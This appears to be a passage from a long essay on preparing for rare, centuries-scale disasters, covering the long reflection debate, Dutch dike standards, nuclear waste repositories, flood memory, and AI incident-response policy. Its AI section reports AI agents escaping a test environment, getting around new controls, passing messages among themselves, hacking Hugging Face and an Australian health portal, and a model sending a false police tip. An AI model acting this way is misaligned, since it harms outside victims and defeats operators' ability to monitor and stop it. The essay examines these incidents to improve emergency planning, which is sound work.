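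In a passage excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill argues for waiting because earlier generations held moral beliefs that now seem appalling, and ours probably does too. He therefore puts a high value on learning more about ethics and keeping options open. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, even ten thousand years of discussion would take up only 0.001% of that time.

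But humanity would still face risks while it reflected. Even if only Ord's estimated natural risk of one in 10,000 per century remained, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving ten thousand years of reflection and a 37% chance of surviving a million. Nobody yet has the protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes that a million-year reflection on Earth would need. The shorter proposals are therefore much easier to justify.

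MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he recommends aiming for an intermediate society that is on course for an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be, and treats the long reflection as one possible version. He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which later generations would probably find abhorrent, and with fixing problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes abundance, very low catastrophic risk, good ways of debating, a wide range of options, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Such stability is hard to combine with keeping options open, and most objections to the long reflection concern this conflict.

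### Would the waiting ever end?

Hanson (2021) objects in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* that people can't stop irreversible change by banning a few dramatic acts, because millions of small choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government.

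Creating such a government could itself be irreversible, causing the lock-in that the proposal is meant to prevent. Hanson expects people to get used to a world in which little changes except the state of the debate, and to come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

Without a strong authority, competition would probably break the arrangement. If twenty governments or companies could send settlers to other stars, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that all twenty would hold back for 300 years would be about one in 400. The first to leave might gain territory that nobody could take from it, and each would know that the others had the same incentive.

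A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that AGI will probably arrive within a century or two, so a reflection lasting several centuries might finish too late for its conclusions to matter. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people's main problem is flaws that make them unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, rather than a lack of time to think. It adds that more time won't cure those flaws.

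One defender in the discussion says most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people may cope with slow change better than Hanson supposes. The same commenter would rather risk an endless reflection than have AI destroy humanity. Hanson replied that he would prefer even an unregulated version of the future in his book *The Age of Em*, a fast-changing economy of emulated human minds, to an eternal reflection. Part of this dispute is about values, which evidence about institutions can't resolve. But someone who dislikes Hanson's preferred future can still share his practical doubt that a world government would ever give up its power.

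A much narrower plan would avoid most of this difficulty. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions. Governments could ban both missions to other stars and AI systems that enforce a constitution nobody can amend, while leaving science, trade and culture alone. Enforcing these bans would still require inspections and cooperation between great powers, but much less control over ordinary life. The plan would also provide less certainty, because values and institutions would keep drifting while people deliberated.

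### Binding rules, expiry dates or preserved options

Anyone who writes a plan meant to last centuries has to decide how binding to make it. A binding rule gives the most protection against a sudden grab for power, but it also preserves any mistakes in it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in February 2026, reports MacAskill's warning that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors we can't yet see. Human institutions have usually limited this damage by failing to enforce old rules, but AI might enforce them perfectly.

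An expiry date reduces the danger by making people decide again, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose ten blocs must all agree to end a ban on interstellar missions, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to end it. The ban will end in only 11% of votes. If the ban instead lapses unless all ten renew it, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to renew it, it will lapse 89% of the time. Requiring unanimity for repeal therefore risks Hanson's endless reflection, while requiring it for renewal risks a race to launch missions. If repeal or renewal needed only seven votes out of ten, no single bloc could veto it.

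The compressed century also makes fixed expiry dates unreliable. A twenty-year ban might cover two hundred years of technological change, or expire just as the first starships become possible. Negotiators could require an immediate review if AI passes an agreed threshold, with the ban extended until the review is finished. They would need to set a final deadline for the review, because otherwise delaying it would become another way to make the ban permanent.

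Preserving options requires some firm rules. If one company can claim the asteroids or one general can command every military robot, everyone else loses their options. The best plan would probably ban a few irreversible acts and put expiry dates on almost all its other rules. For AI, the banned acts might include giving the final decision over all armed force to systems that humans can't replace. Plan A in *AI 2040* comes close to doing this when people lose the ability to shut all the AIs down.

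### If superintelligence comes late or never

Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. In that case, technology might advance by a factor of 3.5, the model's figure for an ordinary century. Flood barriers would wear out at the expected rate, and several generations of officials would inherit preparations for an event that none of them had seen. The main purpose of a century plan would be to keep those preparations usable, which would require replacing retiring experts, updating the tests for dangerous AI and renewing agreements before they lapse. The office in charge may not last a hundred years, so the plan should name a successor in case it closes.

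If superintelligence never comes, some of the work will have been wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of the preparation they recommend would waste little if nobody needed it. That is true of conditional rules for space, which would apply only once their conditions were met, and of safeguards against coups, which are useful in any century. It is less true of slowing AI research or keeping thousands of specialists ready for generations. Planners who can't rule out a late arrival could keep a small team with the authority and budget to expand quickly, and spend the rest of their money on problems that will exist with or without AI.

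## How do societies prepare for disasters that come once in centuries?

Emergency planners describe a rare disaster by its return period, the average interval between events of at least that size. A 1,000-year flood is a water level that a river has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any given year. If the years are independent, last year's flood has no effect on this year's chance, but the name leads people to think that the next one must be centuries away, especially if a town has just had one. There is a 9.5% chance of at least one 1,000-year flood in any century, and a 26% chance of at least one 100-year flood during a thirty-year mortgage.

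A return period also applies to a single place. A country with 200 rivers that flood independently should expect a 1,000-year flood on one of them about every five years, so two in a decade wouldn't show that the engineers had miscalculated.

The estimates are still uncertain, because nobody has measured a river or a sea for a thousand years. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) describes how Dutch researchers extrapolated from high tides at Hook of Holland, where reliable records began in 1888. They found that the chance of the tide reaching a given level halved with every extra 21 centimetres. When they looked only at storms that had followed similar paths, it halved with every extra 25 centimetres. Suppose engineers know the 100-year level and use the smaller figure, adding 1.4 metres to get the 10,000-year level. If the larger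 figure is correct, the sea will exceed their level about once every 4,800 years.

Return periods also change with the climate and with what people build. In *The Use of Foresight and Scenario Planning in Hazard Mitigation*, a guide for American planners, Hurtado and DeAngelis note that today's 100-year storm may become a 50-year storm. Over fifty years, that would raise the chance of at least one such storm from 39% to 64%. They describe a simple way for a town to plan for such changes, in which planners test three policies, such as banning building on a floodplain or allowing it with flood protection, against a "lucky" future, an expected one and a "perfect storm", looking 20 to 50 years ahead. Few American towns have tried this in their disaster plans, partly because federal rules don't address it. Schoonover, Aldrich and Hoyer (2025) point out in *Updating Mental Models of Risk* that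 the national flood insurance programme still uses maps based on past floods.

### How high should a dike be?

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and cost about 10% of the country's yearly output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Until then, engineers had strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, without aiming for a specified level of safety, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*. In October 1953, an adviser to the government's new Delta Commission asked van Dantzig's institute how high the dikes should be.

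Higher dikes cost more to build but reduce the expected damage from floods. Van Dantzig looked for the height at which the two together cost least. In its simplest form, his calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Height to add to the dike | To be calculated |
| *p*₀ | Yearly chance of a flood at the dike's present height | 0.4% |
| *α* | How quickly that chance falls as the dike gets higher | 2.77 per metre, so 25 cm halves it |
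| *V* | Value of everything a flood would destroy | 10 billion guilders |
| *I*′ | Cost of each extra metre | 42 million guilders |
| *δ* | Discount rate | 4% |

The value of the land and the cost per metre come from the cautious end of van Dantzig's estimates, and the chance of a flood is close to his. He assumes that any flood over the dike destroys everything behind it and that people rebuild within a year.

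After builders add *h* metres, the yearly chance of a flood is *p*₀*e*^(−*αh*), so the expected yearly loss is *p*₀*Ve*^(−*αh*). Dividing by *δ* gives the present value of that loss for every future year. If *I*₀ is the cost of starting work at all, then

total cost = *I*₀ + *I*′*h* + *p*₀*Ve*^(−*αh*)/*δ*

The total is lowest when another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives *I*′ = *αp*₀*Ve*^(−*αh*)/*δ*, and therefore

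*h* = (1/*α*) · ln(*αp*₀*V*/(*δI*′))

In the example, the dike should be 1.51 metres higher, which reduces the yearly chance of a flood to about 1 in 16,500. The starting cost *I*₀ doesn't affect the best height, though it could affect whether the work is worth doing.

Because the discount rate appears only inside the logarithm, halving it adds ln 2/*α* to the height. This is 25 centimetres, the same increase that halves the chance of a flood. At 2% the dike should be 1.76 metres higher, and at 1% 2.01 metres. By contrast, cutting the rate from 4% to 2% makes a single benefit a hundred years away worth seven times as much today. People who disagree strongly about what they owe later generations could therefore agree on roughly the same dike.

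But the logarithm also means that doubling *V* to allow for deaths would add only another 25 centimetres, even though this would value each life at around a million guilders on the figures for 1953. Van Dantzig thought that any sum per life that people would accept as a general rule would raise the dikes barely perceptibly. He concluded that officials rather than scientists had to choose how much to add for lives and for the shock of a flood. He also saw no good reason why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

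His fuller calculation allows for the land growing in value and the dikes sinking about 70 centimetres a century relative to the sea. With the most pessimistic plausible value for every input, the dikes at Hook of Holland would need to withstand a sea level of 6.73 metres. He considered that too gloomy and thought a level of about six metres was reasonable.

The economist Carel Eijgenraam later found a mistake in how van Dantzig's calculation treats economic growth. Van Dantzig's solution returns a dike to the same flood probability each time engineers renew it. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) argues that engineers should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, so the acceptable chance of a flood falls as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable. If that value grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the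 dike then needs an extra 25 centimetres of height, plus about as much again to offset sinking. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, which improves on van Dantzig's model, finds that the best policy is to raise dikes periodically.

Van Dantzig's work laid the foundation for legal flood-protection standards that ranged from a 1-in-1,250 yearly chance along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Under the standards that replaced these in 2017, the levels at which managers must start planning improvements range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, or one in a million beside the Borssele nuclear power station. By 2050, nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood.

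The national Delta Programme organises this work. It aims to make the country resilient to climate change by 2050 and considers sea levels to 2100 and beyond, but its fund is budgeted only about 14 years ahead. In 2008 a government committee estimated the cost at €1.2bn to €1.6bn a year until 2050, or about 0.2% of national income at the time. Like the Thames Estuary plan, the programme leaves most of the later decisions to future officials.

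### Waste that stays dangerous for ten thousand years

Dikes depend on people to maintain them, but plutonium storage should not. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from American nuclear weapons work about 650 metres underground, in a layer of salt that slowly closes around it. Under federal rules, the site must have less than a one-in-ten chance of releasing more than a set amount of radioactivity over 10,000 years, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing more than ten times that amount.

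Nobody can test a claim about the next 10,000 years, so analysts model what could go wrong. Much of the risk comes from people, who might drill for the region's oil, gas and potash. Guards and fences could keep drillers out for a while, but analysts may not count on active controls like these for more than 100 years after the site closes, or 1% of the period. After that, they have to assume that people will drill at rates based on the past century. Regulators fixed this assumption because they knew that nobody could forecast what people will be doing in the year 9000.

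Warning signs might still discourage drillers who know nothing about the waste. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published a study in which two teams of specialists, including linguists, anthropologists and archaeologists, designed markers to last the full 10,000 years. Their ideas included fields of giant stone thorns, menacing earthworks and drawings of frightened faces. Written warnings in several languages would range from a simple statement of danger to technical details. The designers also wanted cheap materials, since later people might carry off anything useful.

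A marker that survives may still fail to keep people away. Archaeologists have often ignored warnings on tombs, and a huge field of thorns could attract curious people. When the Environmental Protection Agency approved the site in 1998, it refused to let the operators assume that markers would reduce drilling, so the markers are an extra precaution and the site has to meet the standard without them.

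Even a design that needs no attention after closure depends on careful work before then. The site's worst accident so far happened in 2014, when a drum burst because workers at another laboratory had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, which reacted with the waste. Radioactivity escaped, and the site stopped accepting waste for almost three years.

Finland's Onkalo repository is at that stage. On 23 October 2026, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the government had granted the operator, Posiva, the world's first operating licence for a spent nuclear fuel repository. Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, but it can't start until STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, has carried out a further inspection. In August, Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of the year (*Onkalo SNF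 repository passes safety assessment*, American Nuclear Society, 2026), but it now gives no detailed schedule.

The repository lies about 430 metres down and should isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* reports. Each iron and copper canister will sit in a hole packed with bentonite clay. A STUK official quoted in Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) said safety doesn't depend on any one structure or material. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should still slow the spread of radioactivity.

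STUK took more than four years to reach a conclusion. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the government wanted the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline three times. According to STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* (2025), part of the delay arose because Posiva changed its design, including the type of clay, during the review. Posiva then had to show that the new clay would work for tens of thousands of years. The two extra years were worthwhile, since a mistake will be hard to correct once the tunnels are full.

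Work at Onkalo will continue into the 2120s, when Posiva will fill and close the tunnels. Finland therefore needs a competent operator and regulator for about a century. American analysts may not assume that anyone will guard a closed site for longer than that. Posiva has to submit an updated safety case within ten years. It must also preserve the essential records for the Finnish state, which takes responsibility for the fuel after closure. If those records are lost in 2200, the canisters should still hold, but people will be more likely to dig there by mistake.

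### How quickly people forget

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) conclude in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. They examined 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, during which seven extreme floods occurred. For about a generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again.

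The study covers only seven floods, and people had other reasons to build near rivers, such as trade and water power. Fading memory is still a more convincing explanation than a growing shortage of safe land, which could have pushed people downhill over the centuries but wouldn't explain why they returned to safer ground after each flood.

If people stay cautious for sixty years after a disaster, their caution usually ends before a rare disaster recurs. The chance of sixty years without a 100-year flood is 55%, and for a 1,000-year flood it is 94%. Memory is therefore least useful against the disasters with the longest return periods, which are the ones a long-range plan is supposed to cover.

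Physical reminders of past disasters may help societies prepare. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, only one of which, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory. One possible reason is that people in German towns carved flood marks and put up plaques on well-known buildings afterwards, while nobody marked the Candlemas Flood in Prague. Chroniclers may also have given the Magdalena Flood more attention, so the marks may not fully explain why it was remembered. People can also remember a flood's name and still build where it happened.

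Hundreds of stones along Japan's north-eastern coast carry warnings about past tsunamis. In the village of Aneyoshi, where waves in 1896 and 1933 killed nearly everyone, survivors put up a stone inscribed with a warning not to build below it. Their descendants obeyed, and in 2011 the tsunami stopped about a hundred metres short of the stone. In many other places people had built homes below the stones, and nearly 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster.

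Aneyoshi is one small village, and journalists wrote about it because the stone had worked. Unlike most warnings, its stone gave a precise instruction at the spot where people would have to follow it, and anyone could see if a neighbour hadn't. The warning teams in New Mexico can't rely on neighbours to notice, or on anybody speaking the same language.

Regular practice can also preserve knowledge. Schoonover and colleagues credit rehearsed evacuations, local response teams and accessible supplies with saving thousands of lives in 2011. In Kamaishi, where schools held regular tsunami drills, almost all of the roughly 3,000 pupils survived. Drills work for people who have never met a survivor, but only if schools hold them every year, including years without a disaster. Schoonover and colleagues think governments instead tend to design policies around the latest dramatic disaster and rebuild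 what was there before.

### Planning for the year 2525

In July 2025, Dori Stiefel asked emergency specialists at the Natural Hazards Workshop in the United States to think five hundred years ahead. Stiefel's slides, *500-Year Planning* (2025), propose three "guardrails". Planners should start from their obligations to future generations, use several methods of foresight, and look for unintended or unexpected consequences. Stiefel takes the obligations from a list of twelve that Tonn published in 2021. The list overlaps with Tonn's thousand-year programme but adds duties such as minimising regrets and fully informing people alive now. The practice topics include digital twins (computer models of real places) and how a community might reinvent itself.

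At a workshop in Boston in May 2024, more than a dozen people from government, charities, indigenous communities and universities discussed climate plans for people living 200 or more years from now, according to UMass Boston. They first mapped where present systems were heading, then an ideal future, and then how society might get there.

Stiefel's slides describe a way of thinking but don't include a worked plan for a town, so they can't show whether a 500-year horizon leads to better decisions. One obvious decision it might improve is where to build a town. A town's location can matter for at least 500 years, as the medieval settlements show, and a 1,000-year flood has a 39% chance of happening in that time. The longer horizon matters less for equipment or staffing, which towns will replace many times before 2525.

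### What still works after people forget?

A safe location protects people even if they have no idea why their ancestors chose it, but most other measures need more attention. At the rate van Dantzig estimated, a neglected dike would sink 70 centimetres a century, making a flood seven times as likely. A yearly flood chance of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 1 in 1,400 after one century and 1 in 30 after three. Dutch law addresses this by requiring managers to assess the main defences at least every 12 years, so the assessments don't depend on anyone remembering the 1953 flood.

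Defences can also make people forget a danger faster. Schoonover and colleagues argue that wealth and technology create a false sense of security, and that insurance can encourage people to build on floodplains. After the 1933 tsunami, the Japanese town of Taro began building a ten-metre sea wall. In 2011 a tsunami went over the wall and killed nearly 200 people, some of whom may have felt too safe to leave. The wall could stop smaller waves even if people forgot the danger, but they still needed to know that a larger one was possible.

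Since 2008, gene banks around the world have sent duplicates of their crop seeds to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which now keeps more than 1.3 million samples at −18°C inside an Arctic mountain. The vault is partly designed to survive neglect, so if the power failed, the permafrost would keep the seeds below freezing for a long time. After war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew samples from the vault in 2015, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back.

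That success depended on people who knew what was in the vault and how to grow it. Seeds also die eventually, some within decades, so the gene banks have to grow replacements. Norway had to rebuild the vault's entrance tunnel after meltwater ran into it in 2016, though the water never reached the seeds. The vault could probably survive some decades of neglect, but not a thousand years.

Asteroids are a different problem because astronomers can often predict individual impacts instead of relying on an average frequency. An asteroid 140 metres across hits the Earth about once every 20,000 years on average, which is a 0.5% chance per century. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually say whether it will hit within the next hundred years. NASA and its partners have found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre but fewer than half of those above 140 metres,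 and none of the known ones has a significant chance of hitting in the next century. If the survey of asteroids above 140 metres is 45% complete, the chance that an undiscovered one will hit in the next century is about 0.28%.

Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids above 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline. It now plans to launch a dedicated telescope, NEO Surveyor, by 2028. A finished catalogue would stay useful for decades without much attention, but it would need updating because small disturbances gradually change the asteroids' orbits. Deflecting an asteroid would also take working rockets and a decision to use them.

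| Measure | What later people must do | If they forget for a century |
|---|---|---|
| Building on high ground | Stay there | Existing homes remain safe, but new ones may not be |
| Closed waste repository | Avoid digging into it | The barriers still work |
| Sea dike | Raise and repair it | A flood becomes about seven times as likely |
| Seed vault | Replace ageing seeds and maintain the building | Some seeds die, and nobody may know how to use the rest |
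| Asteroid catalogue | Update orbits and be able to deflect an asteroid | Predictions become unreliable |
| Evacuation drills | Repeat them | They no longer help |

Protective measures that work without upkeep usually cost more at the start and are harder to change. If someone discovers a better clay in 2150, engineers would have to dig up a sealed repository to use it, whereas they can adjust a dike each time they renew it. Paying for such protection makes sense when a hazard changes slowly and is well understood, as with nuclear waste. For rising seas, a fixed defence would be either far too expensive or eventually too low, so planners have little choice but to rely on an organisation that will keep checking whether the defences are adequate.

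## How far ahead do emergency plans for AI look?

Dutch engineers could rely on old tide records because the North Sea changes slowly. AI developers produce systems with new abilities every few months, so last year's incidents are a poor guide to next year's. An AI emergency could also unfold within hours or weeks, while governments may need years to train responders, pass laws that let officials intervene and agree with other countries on whom to call. They then have to maintain these preparations without knowing when they will need them.

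Suppose a serious AI emergency has a 5% chance of happening each year and a government needs three years to build a response team. There is a 14% chance that an emergency comes before the team is ready. Once the team is ready, there is a 60% chance that it waits at least ten years for its first emergency. The government has good reason to build the team quickly, but it may also have to pay the team to practise for a decade before it is needed.

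### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into it from a test environment at OpenAI. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

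| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the system, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
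| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved and stops all work on the main one |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

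OpenAI discovered its part in the compromise nine days after it began. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

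OpenAI had prepared for trouble with an isolated test environment, monitoring software and staff on call. The software raised the alarm two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages agents were leaving for each other. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The tests were stopped, but they restarted on 7 July, and agents had got around the new controls by the next day. An emergency plan therefore needs rules for when to restart as well as when to stop.

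The public depends on OpenAI's own account for much of this. OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the week before OpenAI identified its agents.

### Slow detection and slow warnings

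Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The warning came 84 days after the breach, according to a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

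In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to notice and told the police in early October.

These delays have different causes. In Australia, OpenAI seems to have taken about 54 days to detect the breach and another 30 to report it. In Philadelphia, almost all the delay came before detection. A legal reporting deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, so it would have helped much more in Australia than in Philadelphia. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to two would save at most 13 days, and would not shorten the 72 days before anyone noticed the Philadelphia incident.

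### What the existing plans require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta explain that the law may not have required a report. The attack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count as serious incidents isn't binding.

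American state laws have a similar gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, and they define an incident in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

Federal agencies have chosen a much lower threshold, but their guidance is voluntary. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The misuse that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, two weeks before Hugging Face became a victim, would probably have qualified. The agencies also want companies to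 share near-misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists severity scores, drills and outside auditors among the recommended preparations.

| Plan | Trigger | Who acts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Developer reports to the AI Office | Commission reviews the Act by August 2029, then every four years |
| California's reporting law | Critical safety incident | Developer reports to the state | Officials advise each year, from 2027, on which models and developers it should cover |
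| US federal practices | Agent breaches its operator's controls without instruction | Developer contains the agent and notifies victims and government | Developer checks containment before restarting |
| California's shutdown proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials order a shutdown, and courts can review it | Emergency officials investigate after every order |
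| US–China channel | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The shutdown proposal dates from November 2026. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Legislators would have to create this power, which the state does not have today. The same recommendations would shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours and make developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That demonstration may matter more than the legal power, because even when OpenAI wanted to stop its models in July, it took nine days to find every version.

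Companies also have a reason to keep reports vague. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that an honest account of what engineers knew, and when, would help prevent the next incident but also help anyone suing the company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in November. Limiting liability for companies that report promptly might produce franker reports, but it could also make it harder for victims to win compensation.

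Some governments now include AI in their general emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain's 2023 National Risk Register assessed the likelihood of accidents over five years and of attacks over two, but classed AI as a "chronic" risk that develops slowly. Officials who treat AI as a slow problem may not arrange for staff to take emergency calls at night.

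Other documents are advice to governments. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), urges governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and to design security into systems from the start. This advice isn't binding and has no deadline for review. Lawmakers who want to turn such advice into a duty also need a workable way to specify when the duty applies. Apollo Research (2025) points out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that several laws and company policies refer to "loss of control" although policymakers have no shared, practical definition of it.

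### The US–China incident channel

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, writes that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the attack would have caused an international crisis. Nobody traced the attack to OpenAI for nine days. If the target had been a power company in the United States or China, officials might well have suspected the other country's government.

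American and Chinese leaders met in California in 2023 and discussed an emergency channel for AI. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

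The two governments agreed to set up the channel in September 2026, nearly three years after the first discussion. Two months later, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

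Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but Chan's probably wouldn't have. Triolo's lower threshold would also produce many more alerts. According to TechRadar, four companies disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half affected outsiders.

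Triolo adds that each government first needs a system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't noticed or hasn't reported. The channel would be more useful if either side could also ask whether an unexplained attack came from the other's models without making an accusation. Unlike a treaty to delay superintelligence, it wouldn't require either country to give anything up, so it has a better chance of surviving a change of government.

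### Lessons from nuclear accidents and pandemics

Nuclear safety offers a close precedent for a channel through which governments warn each other about AI incidents. In April 1986, Swedish technicians detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to warn others of a radioactive release that could cross borders and affect their safety. They could agree quickly because the disaster had just happened and because radiation is easy to measure, whereas no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI incident.

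The rules for reporting epidemics may be a better model for the trigger. Governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. This applies even if they haven't identified the disease. Governments could adopt a similar test for AI based on an incident's effects, which would remain usable as AI systems change.

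Emergency exercises from other fields also transfer well to AI. American nuclear plants hold a major one every two years. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one AI exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such exercises can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, but not whether engineers can stop a model, so companies also need technical drills. One complaint in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) is that response capacity exists only on paper.

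Stockpiles are useful only if they don't depend on the details of the threat. Iodine tablets, for example, protect the thyroid against radioactive iodine from any reactor. For AI, the nearest equivalents are offline backups, spare computers and paper procedures that let a hospital keep treating patients. Software that recognises the behaviour of today's agents is less suitable for stockpiling because it may not work against later ones.

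A power to shut down AI models has limits that nuclear regulators don't face, because models can be copied over the internet. OpenAI could lock away its research model because the company had never released it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, there would be no single company that officials could order to stop it.

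Planners also have to revise AI plans much more often than other emergency plans. If the relevant capability doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold between annual reviews and 256-fold between reviews four years apart. It makes more sense to repeat technical drills before each major new model goes into testing, and to keep the less frequent reviews for laws and agreements.

Some responses will have to be automatic. Participants at a workshop described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers work for public policy, but the case for them is stronger inside a company's test environment, where a false alarm may waste a day's work. Shutting down a model used by hospitals because of a false alarm could endanger patients.

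### General resilience or AI-specific plans?

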